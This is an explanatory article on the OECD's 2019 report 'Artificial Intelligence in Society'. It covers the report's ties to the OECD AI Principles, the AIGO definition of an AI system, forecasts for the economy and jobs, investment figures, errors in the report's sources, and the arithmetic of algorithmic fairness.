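# The OECD's 2019 report "Artificial Intelligence in Society"

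## What is the report, and did it ground the OECD AI Principles?

*Artificial Intelligence in Society* is a 148-page survey of artificial intelligence and AI policy that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published on 11 June 2019. The OECD is an intergovernmental body, mostly of high-income democracies, in which governments compare policies, pool statistics and agree on standards. Its Council had already adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence on 22 May. This legal instrument contains the OECD AI Principles, which consist of five values for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. Because the Principles were adopted before the report was published, the dates don't support the simple claim that they were based on it, although both documents came from the same committee and cover much of the same ground.

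An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding. In the notes to the current edition of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD describes this type of instrument as a political commitment and expects adhering governments to "do their best" to carry it out. OECD Decisions, by contrast, bind all members except those that abstain. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere to a Recommendation. When the OECD (2019) announced the Principles, it counted 42 adhering countries, made up of its 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the organisation. In the announcement, the OECD also cited its Privacy Guidelines, another non-binding text, which underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

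### Authors and contents

Karine Perset, Nobuhisa Nishigata and Luis Aranda, all from the OECD's Digital Economy Policy Division, were the report's core authors, and Perset also edited it. In the acknowledgements, they thank contributors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD, and acknowledge support from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. They worked under the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), whose government delegates commented on and amended the text. CDEP also proposed the Recommendation.

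The report has five chapters on AI "in the present and near term", as the OECD's foreword puts it. Chapter 1 describes the technology and explains what an AI system is. Chapter 2 treats AI as a general-purpose technology that can raise productivity across many sectors once firms make complementary investments, and tracks investment in AI start-ups. Chapter 3 covers ten areas of use, including transport, farming, health and criminal justice. Chapter 4 discusses the problems AI raises for public policy. Chapter 5 surveys what governments, companies, unions and international bodies were doing about AI at the time.

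### The order of events

The OECD's work on AI began with a forum in November 2016 and a conference in Paris in October 2017, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", which the report draws on. In May 2018, more than a year before the report was published, the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) agreed to form a group of experts to scope principles for AI, and it was already aiming for a Recommendation in 2019.

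The group called itself AIGO, for AI Group of Experts at the OECD. It had more than 50 members, and the OECD's list of participants includes ministries, trade unions, IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a notice from the trade unions' advisory committee, TUAC, the group first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018. It met three more times, in Paris in November, at MIT in January 2019 and in Dubai in February.

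On 10 October 2018, two weeks after the first meeting, two of the report's authors briefed a network of parliamentarians. Their slides, *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), list three projects under way: an analytical report on "AI in Society", a policy observatory, and the scoping of principles with a view to a possible Recommendation, which is followed by a question mark. The slides list these as parallel projects and do not present the report as a first stage leading to the principles.

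The slides also show what changed after October. They described AI as "equipping systems with cognitive functions" so that they act appropriately and with foresight, and sorted the policy problems under the seven headings of a broader OECD project on digitalisation, such as access, jobs and trust. The published report instead uses AIGO's description of an AI system, and its chapter 4 covers the policy problems value by value, in the order of the Recommendation. The slide on principles already gave inclusive growth, human values, transparency and accountability as examples. The list of values was therefore taking shape before chapter 4 had its final form, and the chapter seems to have been rearranged to fit the list.

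The finished report came too late to shape the wording of the Principles. CDEP approved the final draft of the Recommendation at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, an AIGO member who attended, dates the approval to the 15th in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (Dixon, 2019). The committee declassified the report 26 days later, on 10 April. The Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May, and the OECD published the report on 11 June. Later that month, the G20 leaders, meeting in Osaka, welcomed AI principles drawn from the Recommendation.

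Delegates could, however, have read the report in draft well before March. The best evidence that it had some influence is in the background note that the OECD attached to the Recommendation. There the OECD credits earlier "analytical and measurement work" with having shown that AI needed a stable policy environment at international level. It describes that work as an overview of the technology, a map of economic and social impacts, a set of policy considerations and a survey of initiatives, which is close to the report's table of contents. So the research that became the report probably helped to persuade CDEP that a Recommendation was worth having. But this is the OECD's own account, written after the fact, and it concerns why CDEP wanted a Recommendation, not where the content came from. On the content, the note states that CDEP developed its draft "drawing on the final output document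 of the AIGO".

AIGO's own account, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, also links the Recommendation to the group's work. The OECD published it on 15 November 2019. In the abstract, the OECD writes that AIGO's common understanding of what an AI system is and its framework for the stages of a system's life "informed the draft Recommendation", and does not mention the report. The paper is weak as independent confirmation, because it appeared six months after the adoption and its abstract reuses sentences from the report's preface by Angel Gurría, then the OECD's Secretary-General. But Gurría also writes in that preface that the book "draws on" AIGO's work and that the group's debates "inspired" the Recommendation. In its *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), written for a later expert network, the OECD still calls the group's scoping proposal "foundational work".

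A little evidence also comes from outside the secretariat. TUAC reported that AIGO's task was to contribute to the scope and content of the principles, and complained that collective bargaining and "just transition funds" were missing from some debates about AI. The adopted Recommendation includes labour rights, social dialogue and a "fair transition" for workers, but not collective bargaining or transition funds. This looks like a negotiated result, though it doesn't prove that the unions' seats in AIGO produced it.

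AIGO's work therefore contributed to both texts, and many of the same people worked on both. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both AIGO and CDEP. Taylor Reynolds and Jonathan Frankle of MIT and Ryan Budish of Harvard sat in AIGO and contributed to the report. The report's acknowledgements also name all four moderators of AIGO's two technical subgroups. Because of this overlap, it is not possible to trace every idea to one text or the other, but the description of an AI system can be traced clearly.

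### What AIGO meant by an AI system

AIGO set up a subgroup in November 2018 to describe an AI system in terms that policy makers could follow and engineers would accept. The subgroup started from the concept of an intelligent agent in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. AIGO approved the description in February 2019, and Chapter 1 of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* contains the full version.

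At the most general level, an AI system has sensors, operational logic and actuators. Sensors collect raw data from an environment. The operational logic uses the data and a set of objectives to produce an output, which can be a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Actuators use the output to change the environment. Sensors and actuators can be machines or people, so an employee who acts on a computer's recommendation counts as an actuator. The environment can be real, in which case the system usually observes only part of it, or virtual, such as a board game that is fully observable.

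AIGO then described the operational logic, whose core is a model that represents all or part of the environment. Model building can start from data or expert knowledge, and is done either by hand or through machine learning, which finds patterns in examples. Model inference derives an output from the finished model. Objectives and performance measures, such as accuracy, guide both processes. A model made of fixed rules may yield a single recommendation, while a probabilistic one may yield several, with different levels of confidence.

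Separating how a model is built from how conclusions are drawn from it lets one description cover both a rulebook that experts wrote by hand and a neural network trained on millions of records. It also helps locate faults, since skewed data enter when the model is built, but a person can still misapply the output of a sound model.

The report's simplest illustration is a credit-scoring system, which assesses whether people are creditworthy. Its environment is the real population of borrowers and applicants. Machines supply historical data on people's profiles and on whether they repaid their loans, and humans supply a set of rules. The system uses these inputs to perceive who is repaying. Model building then automatically produces a model from the records, for instance a statistical model that relates a person's profile to the chance of repayment. Model inference applies that model to an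 applicant and produces a credit score, which is a recommendation to grant or refuse the loan. The OECD does not name the actuator in this example, but under its scheme either a loan officer or software could be the actuator. The environment changes when someone does or doesn't get a loan, and later repayments become new data.

AIGO's definition packs most of this into a few lines. An AI system is a "machine-based system" that, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", can produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments, with varying levels of autonomy. The definition that the OECD Council adopted in the Recommendation is nearly identical. The difference is a sentence in the middle, which the Recommendation lacks and the report keeps, on how the system does it: it perceives an environment through its inputs, abstracts what it perceives into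 a model, and uses inference to form options. Someone with only the Recommendation learns what an AI system produces and has to go to chapter 1 for the mechanism. (The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, and inference from input is now part of it.)

A second AIGO subgroup worked out the AI system lifecycle, which has four phases:

1. **Design, data and modelling.** The developers set the objectives and assumptions, gather, clean and document the data, and build or choose a model. For a credit score, this is where a bank decides what should count as creditworthy and which loan records to use.
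2. **Verification and validation.** They run and tune the model and test how well it performs on several dimensions.
3. **Deployment.** They pilot the system in live use, check that it works with older systems and complies with regulation, and manage the changes it brings to the organisation.
4. **Operation and monitoring.** The operators keep assessing the system's recommendations and effects, including the unintended ones, and go back to an earlier phase or retire the system if they find a problem.

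The phases often repeat and need not come in this order. AIGO did not intend the lifecycle as a new technical standard, but the Recommendation relies on it to define who has duties. The Council defined "AI actors" as the people and organisations that play an active role in the lifecycle, and most of the duties in the five values fall on them. A bank that buys and runs a scoring system is an AI actor, even if it never trained a model. An applicant it scores is a stakeholder, the wider term for everyone the system involves or affects.

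### Where chapter 4 follows the Principles and what it adds

In the foreword, the OECD writes that chapter 4 "supports" the Principles, first the values and then the national policies. The table lists the ten items of the 2019 Principles beside the chapter's headings.

| Recommendation, May 2019 | Heading in chapter 4 |
| --- | --- |
| **Values** | |
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Inclusive and sustainable growth and well-being |
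| Human-centred values and fairness | The same |
| Transparency and explainability | The same |
| Robustness, security and safety | The same |
| Accountability | The same |
| **Recommendations to governments** | |
| Investing in AI research and development | Investment in AI research and development |
| Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Enabling digital ecosystem for AI |
| Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Policy environment for AI innovation |
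| Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Preparing for job transformation and building skills |
| International co-operation for trustworthy AI | None |

The report and the Recommendation even share some wording. The Recommendation makes accountability depend on the actors' roles, the context and "the state of art", and the accountability section of the report's chapter 4 uses the same slightly odd English. CDEP settled the Recommendation's text before it declassified the report, and the foreword lists the Recommendation among the work the report builds on, so the report's wording most likely came either from the Recommendation or from AIGO's papers, which would then be the source for both.

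The last row is the exception. Chapter 4 of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) covers "four policy areas" for governments but has no section on international co-operation, which chapter 5 touches on in its survey of international initiatives. Chapter 4 instead ends with a single paragraph on measurement, which matches the Recommendation only loosely. The Recommendation's final clause on international co-operation also deals with measurement, but the Council wanted metrics that would let countries compare their AI research and deployment, while the paragraph in chapter 4 is about measuring how well AI systems perform.

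Artificial Intelligence in Society adds explanation that would be too long for a legal instrument. The Recommendation gives accountability one sentence and transparency a short list, while chapter 4 of the report runs to about thirty pages before its references. On a digital ecosystem, for example, the Recommendation tells governments little more than to consider "mechanisms, such as data trusts" for sharing data. The report explains why holders of data are reluctant to share them. Cleaning and curating data costs money, sharing can expose private information or trade secrets, and overlapping laws leave it unclear who owns data that several parties helped to create. One response is data trusts, which act as trusted intermediaries between those who hold data and those who want to use them. The report also describes two cryptographic methods. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data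 that stay encrypted, and secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The report warns that both may be hard to scale because they need a lot of computing power.

The report does the same for the other policies. It supports the Recommendation's call for long-term public investment in research by arguing that AI is an "invention of a method of invention", a tool that speeds up discovery in other fields. It also gives an estimate that the largest AI experiment of the day had used 300,000 times the computing power of the largest one six years before. On the Recommendation's "controlled environment" for testing AI systems, the report discusses regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision), innovation centres and policy labs. It suggests that governments run such experiments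 like start-ups and drop the failures quickly.

This makes the Principles easier to understand, but it is weaker evidence that the recommended policies work. *Artificial Intelligence in Society* does not evaluate whether data trusts or sandboxes achieve what governments want from them. Elsewhere in the chapter, it acknowledges that evidence-based analysis of AI's effects on intellectual property, small firms, jobs and skills was only beginning.

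## What did the report expect AI to do to the economy and to jobs, and how has that held up?

*Artificial Intelligence in Society* bases its economic analysis on the idea that AI makes prediction cheaper. In chapter 2, the OECD defines prediction broadly, as the use of data to fill in missing information. This includes a bank estimating whether a borrower will default, a doctor inferring a cause from symptoms, and a typist turning speech into text. The OECD cites the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who make the same case in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018).

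When the price of a good falls, people buy more of it, so as prediction gets cheaper, the argument goes, firms will treat more of their problems as prediction problems. People also buy less of the good's substitutes, as coffee drinkers buy less tea when coffee gets cheaper. The substitute for machine prediction is human prediction, and the OECD expected fewer people to do that kind of work, much as few people now do arithmetic for a living. But people buy more of the good's complements, such as cream and sugar for the coffee. Machine prediction's complements are the other parts of a decision, namely data, action and judgment, so demand for those should rise.

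Judgment means working out what an outcome is worth. A forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether someone takes an umbrella also depends on how much they dislike getting wet and how much they dislike carrying one. The OECD expected judgment to stay with people and become more valuable.

The gains also depend on other investments. The OECD compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and computing. A firm needs systems that keep collecting data, staff who know how to use it, and new ways of working. Many existing processes exist only to cope with uncertainty. Airport lounges, for example, make waiting comfortable for travellers who arrived early because they couldn't predict how long the journey and the security queue would take. Better predictions could make the lounge unnecessary, but the airport saves nothing until someone redesigns the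 building.

This part of the argument has held up, at least in the OECD's own view. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) find in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* that generative AI appears to spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions, which are the defining features of such a technology. They too warn that productivity gains may not come immediately.

The word "prediction" fits current systems less well. It is still literally true of how a language model produces text, one predicted piece after another. But the economic argument depends on a division of labour in which the machine predicts and a person then judges and acts. An AI agent that has to fix a fault in a program reads the code, chooses a change to try, edits the files, runs the tests and starts again if they fail. One can call each step a prediction of what a good programmer would do next, but then the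 word covers nearly all office work and no longer helps to tell which tasks will stay with people. The agent is also acting, and it makes many small judgments on the way. What remains with the person is mostly the judgment at either end, about what to ask for and whether the result is good enough. Substitution therefore reaches further than chapter 2 suggests. (The description of an AI system in chapter 1 copes better, since it allows software to carry out the actions.)

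In 2019 the OECD repeated a 2016 estimate that AI could raise labour productivity in 12 developed economies by up to 40% by 2035, compared with a baseline. That is nearly 1.8% a year over 19 years. The OECD's current figure is lower, though both are projected upper limits. Its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, told a summit in India that AI could add up to one percentage point a year over the next decade if adoption is strong (transcript in Digital Watch, *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, 2026).

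### Investment, then and now

Chapter 2 also measures how much money investors were putting into AI start-ups. The OECD used the July 2018 version of Crunchbase, a commercial database of innovative companies, to identify 3,125 AI start-ups founded after 2000. Crunchbase had classed 2,436 of them under artificial intelligence, and the other 689 used terms such as "machine learning" or "virtual assistant" in their short descriptions. Private equity investment in AI start-ups doubled between 2016 and 2017, to USD 16 billion. AI start-ups' share of all private equity investment in start-ups rose from 3% in 2011 to about 12% in the first half of 2018.

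The OECD acknowledges that this method has weaknesses. Companies report much of the information themselves, and start-ups have a reason to call themselves AI companies when investors want to fund AI, so some of the rise may be relabelling. New deals reach the database late, which probably makes the 2018 figures too low. About 26% of the deals had no reported amount, so the OECD used the average of smaller deals (under USD 10 million) from the same country and period. These estimates make up only about 6% of the total value, so they can't change the results much.

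The current figures are far larger. The OECD's 2026 brief *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses data from the analysis firm Preqin that the OECD hosts on its AI Policy Observatory.

| | 2019 report | 2026 brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database | Crunchbase | Preqin |
| Companies | 3,125 start-ups founded after 2000 | More than 33,000 AI firms |
| Type of investment | Private equity in start-ups | Venture capital |
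| Amount in AI | USD 16 billion (2017) | USD 258.7 billion (2025) |
| AI's share of all such investment | 12% (first half of 2018) | 61% (2025) |
| Share going to US firms | Two-thirds (2011 to mid-2018) | 75% (2025) |
| Share going to Chinese firms | 36% (2017) | 5% (2025) |
| Share of value in deals over USD 100 million | 66% (first half of 2018) | 73% (2025) |

The sixteenfold difference between the two amounts evidently reflects the newer data's much broader coverage as well as growth in investment. The Preqin series already stands at USD 8.3 billion in 2012, roughly what the Crunchbase series shows for 2016. Preqin also adds old deals retroactively. Within the Preqin series alone, investment in AI firms grew about 31 times between 2012 and 2025.

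AI's share of venture capital nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, from about a third to 61%, because investors put less money into everything else. Venture capital in AI firms was USD 257.3 billion in 2021 and almost exactly the same in 2025, after falling by more than half in between. Total venture capital dropped by about 47% over the same four years. The OECD was right in 2019 to expect AI investment to keep rising over the whole period, but it did not warn of such a steep fall.

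The money also goes to different kinds of companies. Self-driving vehicle start-ups received 30% of AI start-up investment by mid-2018, and the largest deal of 2017 was USD 3 billion for Toutiao, a Chinese service that recommends content. In 2025 the OECD put 42% of AI venture capital under "IT infrastructure and hosting", a category that is not in Chapter 2 of the 2019 report and that includes general-model developers such as Anthropic and Mistral.

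### Ten areas of use

The ten areas in chapter 3 are transport, farming, health care, science, finance, advertising and marketing, criminal justice, security, public administration, and virtual and augmented reality. For each, the OECD mostly describes what companies and researchers had built, then the obstacles to wider use. Its examples have fared very differently, as driverless cars and credit scoring show.

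MIT researchers wrote the part on transport. They use a standard scale that runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). A level 4 car needs no human to take over, but works only in certain places or conditions. Tesla and Zoox were aiming for level 4 in 2020, Ford, Baidu and Audi/Volkswagen in 2021, and Renault-Nissan in 2022. Toyota, BMW, Volvo and Hyundai were more cautious, and were closer to the truth. In 2022 Ford closed Argo AI, the self-driving company in which it had invested USD 1 billion. Waymo did open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It took what the chapter calls the "everything somewhere" approach, with full automation only on roads that the company has mapped in detail. The chapter also includes an estimate that driverless cars could save 21,700 lives a year in the United States if 90% of vehicles were automated.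 Nobody can test that yet, because adoption is still far below even the 10% in the estimate's lower scenario.

Credit scoring is a purer example of AI lowering the cost of prediction. Online lenders had begun to use "alternative data", such as the type of phone or browser an applicant has, alongside the usual record of loans and payments. The OECD cites a 2018 study by Tobias Berg and colleagues, reporting that the American FICO credit score predicted default with 68.3% accuracy, alternative data with 69.6%, and the two together with 73.6%. The gain from combining them suggests that each contains information the other lacks, so a lender should use both. That conclusion stands, but the OECD's description of the study is imprecise. Berg and colleagues studied customers of a German online shop and used a German credit bureau's score, not FICO. Their percentages measure how well a model ranks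 borrowers by risk, where guessing would get 50%, rather than the share of its predictions that are correct.

### How many jobs?

In chapter 4, the OECD expects AI to replace people in some tasks, complement them in others and create new kinds of work, but it stresses that estimates of the total effect vary widely. In the best-known estimate, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, a follow-up OECD study on AI and adult skills, explains their method. Experts rated whether machines could do 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then related the ratings to three kinds of task that were hard to automate: perception and manipulation in messy surroundings, creative work such as composing music, and social work such as negotiating. They used the results to predict the risk for more than 600 other occupations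 and counted the Americans employed in the high-risk ones. An article reposted on beSpacific quotes their time frame as "over the next decade or two", which the OECD's report shortens to the next 10 to 15 years.

The OECD's preferred estimate, from Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), was that 14% of jobs in 32 countries were at high risk, meaning a probability of automation above 70%. A further 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%, and the OECD expected substantial changes in how people do these jobs. The high-risk group comes to more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). The high-risk share ranged from 6% of jobs in Norway to 33% in Slovakia (Suta, 2018).

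Nedelkoska and Quintini started from Frey and Osborne's expert ratings but applied them to individual jobs. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks people what they do at work. Quintini explains in a later presentation, *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (2019), that the Canadian part of the survey mattered because it records occupations in enough detail to match the original ratings.

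Rating individual jobs lowers the estimate because people in the same occupation do different tasks. Suppose bookkeeping gets a risk of 75%. Rating whole occupations would then put every bookkeeper at high risk. But some bookkeepers mostly enter figures, while others spend half the week advising clients or negotiating with suppliers, and the second group's jobs may fall below the 70% line. Rating individual jobs can also add a few people from occupations that look safe, but it removes many more. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn had earlier used a similar method and estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD countries.

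The lower estimates are better because jobs with the same title differ, but they still depend on what experts in 2013 thought would be hard to automate. Generative AI now composes music and writes persuasive text, so a bookkeeper who drafts advice to clients is less protected from automation by that work than before. The 14% estimate describes the technology of its time, as the OECD says, and is not an upper limit.

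In February 2026 Cormann said that about 27% of employment is in occupations at the highest risk of automation once AI is taken into account. This figure and the 14% from 2018 don't show a trend, because the earlier figure was based on individual jobs rather than whole occupations.

The report also has some evidence of actual job losses, which none of these figures measure. OECD analysts found that employment in highly automatable occupations had fallen in 82% of regions across 16 European countries, while in 60% of regions growth in less automatable jobs made up for the loss. The OECD took this to mean that automation was changing the mix of jobs without reducing the total. Later research loosely fits that view. The OECD's follow-up cites a 2019 study in which occupations more exposed to AI had faster wage growth but no difference in employment. It also cites Michael Webb's 2020 study of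 patents, which found that AI overlaps most with the work of college graduates, consistent with the OECD's earlier expectation that AI would affect higher-skilled tasks. Both studies came before ChatGPT, and Cormann's 27% is again an estimate of risk, so the OECD's optimism about the total number of jobs is still largely untested for current AI.

Another number in chapter 4 needs more caution than the text suggests. The OECD writes that AI in 2017 could answer the literacy questions in the Survey of Adult Skills at a level comparable to 89% of adults. This comes from Stuart Elliott's study for the OECD, *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*. No computer took the test; experts in 2016 judged which questions the technology could handle. In the follow-up study, the OECD describes the result as similar to the performance of adults at Level 2 on the survey's scale, and more than half of adults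 are at or below that level. The 89% seems to come from also counting people at a level that AI was only "close to reproducing". Current language models can handle reading questions of this kind, so the claim was premature.

The OECD report repeats an International Transport Forum estimate that 50% to 70% of the roughly 6.4 million professional lorry driving jobs in the United States and Europe could disappear by 2030, a loss of 3.2 to 4.5 million. Driverless trucks could cut operating costs by about 30%, which gives companies a reason to adopt them. But the estimate depends on these trucks becoming common within a decade, and with 2030 about three years away, a loss on that scale now looks very unlikely by then.

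### Checking the sources

The OECD's own research is the report's best evidence, but much of the other evidence in chapter 4 comes from companies and the press. The 40% productivity gain is from a press release by the consulting firm Accenture, and the forecast of two million net new jobs by 2025 is from one by Gartner, a market research firm. The claim that AI predicts share prices better than finance professionals rests on a magazine article from 2010. The OECD cites Frey and Osborne's study of occupations, first released in 2013, for a claim that AI beat doctors at diagnosing rare cancers in 2016. In chapter 3, the claim that one strawberry-picking robot can replace 30 workers appears in a table of farming start-ups that gives the companies' own websites as its source.

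Scientific papers are safer sources only if the report describes them correctly, and it misdescribes at least one. According to the OECD, a radiologist and an AI system working together identified tuberculosis on X-rays of the chest with a net accuracy of 100%, which neither could match separately. Lakhani and Sundaram (2017), whom it cites for this, did not find it.

The researchers collected 1,007 chest X-rays and set aside 150 for testing, half from patients with tuberculosis and half from healthy people. They trained two neural networks on the rest. Combined, the networks classified 96% of the test images correctly. A radiologist who didn't know the diagnoses then read the 13 images on which the networks disagreed, and got them all right. With the radiologist's readings included, the method classified 148 of the 150 images correctly, or 98.7%. The two errors were patients with tuberculosis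 whose X-rays both networks had classified as normal, so the radiologist never saw them.

The 100% figure is the radiologist's accuracy on 13 images and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, not the overall accuracy. The journal publisher's press release, RSNA's *Artificial Intelligence May Help Diagnose Tuberculosis in Remote Areas* (2017), correctly gives a net accuracy of "close to 99 percent". The comparison with humans has no basis, since the radiologist did not read the other 137 images. A later study that did compare the two, *Deep learning detection of active pulmonary tuberculosis at chest radiography*, reported more modest results. The AI found 88% of cases and the radiologists found 75%, but the AI correctly cleared 79% of people without the disease, compared with 84% for the radiologists.

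The error is small in percentage points, but it matters because the OECD uses this example to show that people and machines do better together, an idea central to its hopes for jobs. The paper supports only part of that idea, by showing that a radiologist improved on the AI.

### Policies for the transition

Because the OECD expected AI to shift work more than eliminate it, its proposals mainly aim to help people through the change. The report lists social safety nets, health insurance, progressive taxation of labour and capital, and education, but gives no tax rates, costs or order of priority.

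The report expects demand for specialists who build AI, workers in every field who can use it, and people with abilities that complement it, such as critical thinking and empathy. It cites a Finnish proposal for training vouchers and the United Kingdom's decision to double its visas for exceptional talent to 2,000 a year. Access to training has turned out to be the harder problem. According to Cormann's speech, 23% of adults with low literacy skills take part in relevant AI training, compared with 61% of those with higher skills. The workers with the fewest other options are therefore the least likely to retrain, and Cormann called for shorter, more flexible courses that fit people's jobs.

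If data become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper, it matters who has access to them. Besides discussing data trusts, the OECD suggests that governments open up public-sector data, help people move their personal data between services, and set up exchanges where small firms can get data. It also wants small firms to have better access to cloud computing and to research from public institutes.

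The OECD presents two views of how data affects competition and doesn't choose between them. A company with slightly better data may win more customers, who supply more data, until no rival can catch up. But each extra batch of data may improve predictions less than the last, which would shrink the leader's advantage. The OECD also says pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms. Competition law would be hard to apply in that case because it requires evidence of a "meeting of the minds".

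This analysis overlooks computing power as a source of market power. The OECD treats data and expertise as the likely sources, and attributes most of the concern about large AI companies to their role as online platforms. In 2025, however, five deals accounted for about a quarter of all venture capital in AI, and investors put more into computing infrastructure and model developers than into any other part of the industry. A start-up competing in these areas needs billions of dollars as well as data, and the report's proposals for data exchanges and cloud access for small firms would not provide that money.

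## What does the report say about trust, accountability and safety?

Holding an AI system's makers to account requires some way of checking the system, and the OECD opens chapter 4 by explaining why this is hard. An auditor can read a program made of hand-written rules one rule at a time to find the faulty one. A neural network instead consists of a very large set of numbers, which training has adjusted until the outputs fit the data, and even its developers may not know why it produces a given result. Some systems also keep learning after release, and a bad decision may appear only under conditions that are hard to recreate.

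A bank can delete the sex of loan applicants from its records, but a model may still infer it from a proxy, such as what they buy. The OECD points out that this can be detected only by collecting the sensitive data. Checking for discrimination therefore conflicts with the usual privacy advice to collect as little data as possible.

The chapter then discusses the five values. Its section on inclusive growth has the least substance. The OECD worries that a few companies and countries hold most of the skills, data and computing power, and cites a Canadian proposal for a global fund to set up AI centres in low- and middle-income countries. The section otherwise mostly lists projects, and it gives governments no way to measure whether poorer people are benefiting from AI.

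### Human rights and fairness

The OECD argues that human rights have practical advantages over a company's ethical code, because they come with courts, case law and a vocabulary that most countries accept. But human rights law is directed at states rather than companies, it is enforced only within national borders, and it is better at remedying serious harm to a few people than slight harm to many.

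"Personal data", the central term in privacy law, is hard to define because data that look impersonal today may identify a person once someone combines them with another data set. In 2007, researchers identified individual Netflix customers by matching supposedly anonymous rental records with reviews on the film site IMDb.

According to the chapter, lawyers distinguish individual fairness, or treating everyone alike regardless of sex or race, from group fairness, which means that outcomes should not differ systematically between groups. Software designers have several versions of these ideas. In the "unaware" approach, the system never receives the sensitive attribute, though other data can act as a proxy for it. "Fairness through awareness" means treating similar people similarly, so someone has to decide who counts as similar. Group approaches compare results across groups, for example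 by requiring equal error rates for men and women.

The OECD writes that these notions of fairness "cannot all be simultaneously achieved". A page later, it says only that satisfying several at once is "difficult", citing Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016). The first statement is correct for some combinations and can be proved in a few lines.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label (45% against 23% in the data). The score's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both were right. To see how, define four quantities for each group:

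- p, the base rate, is the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. It also wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR of the others. Since PPV is the correct flags as a share of all flags, the wrong flags divided by the correct ones must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

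FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only p/(1 − p) differs on the right side of the equation, so their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 60% and FNR is 30% in both groups, and each group has 600 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffenders | 300 (50%) | 120 (20%) |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 210 | 84 |
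| Everyone with a high-risk label | 350 | 140 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 140 of 300 | 56 of 480 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 12% |

A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A as in group B. If group A's false positive rate were lowered to match group B's while PPV (the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend) stayed at 60%, the tool would miss more than 80% of group A's reoffenders. Using a different cut-off for each group can equalise the error rates, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, but then two people with the same score can get different labels. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes.

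(The 2016 version of the paper, which the OECD cites, contains a slip. In it Chouldechova states that a score with the same meaning in both groups will also have the same PPV in both at any cut-off. In the revision, Chouldechova (2017) corrects this. The identity doesn't depend on it.)

Later work has qualified the result but not overturned it. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small differences between groups and found many models that were approximately fair by several measures. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites evidence that this gets easier as models improve. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since with a PPV of 90% and an FNR of 10%, the false positive rates in the example fall to 10% and 2.5%. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), a designer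 can even satisfy both criteria exactly if people change their behaviour in response to the classifier. The identity still holds, so an imperfect classifier can do this only if the groups' base rates converge.

The OECD concludes that policy should inform these design choices, but offers little help in making them. It observes that false negatives often cost more than false positives, as when a bank lends to someone who defaults. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. But a false alarm harms a different person, the defendant who stays in jail, and a ratio of costs doesn't settle what society owes that person. The base rate, p, is also open to question. The OECD warns that if an algorithm sends police to "high crime" areas, they will record more crime there, and the new records will bias the algorithm further.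 The identity takes p as given, so it doesn't correct for bias in how police recorded crime.

### Three ways to make a system transparent

By transparency, policy makers usually mean openness about how a decision is made, who takes part and which factors count. Engineers mean that people can understand how a system was built, trained and deployed. Neither group usually wants the code, which may contain trade secrets and which few people could interpret.

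The OECD compares three approaches from *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a paper by a Harvard group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists.

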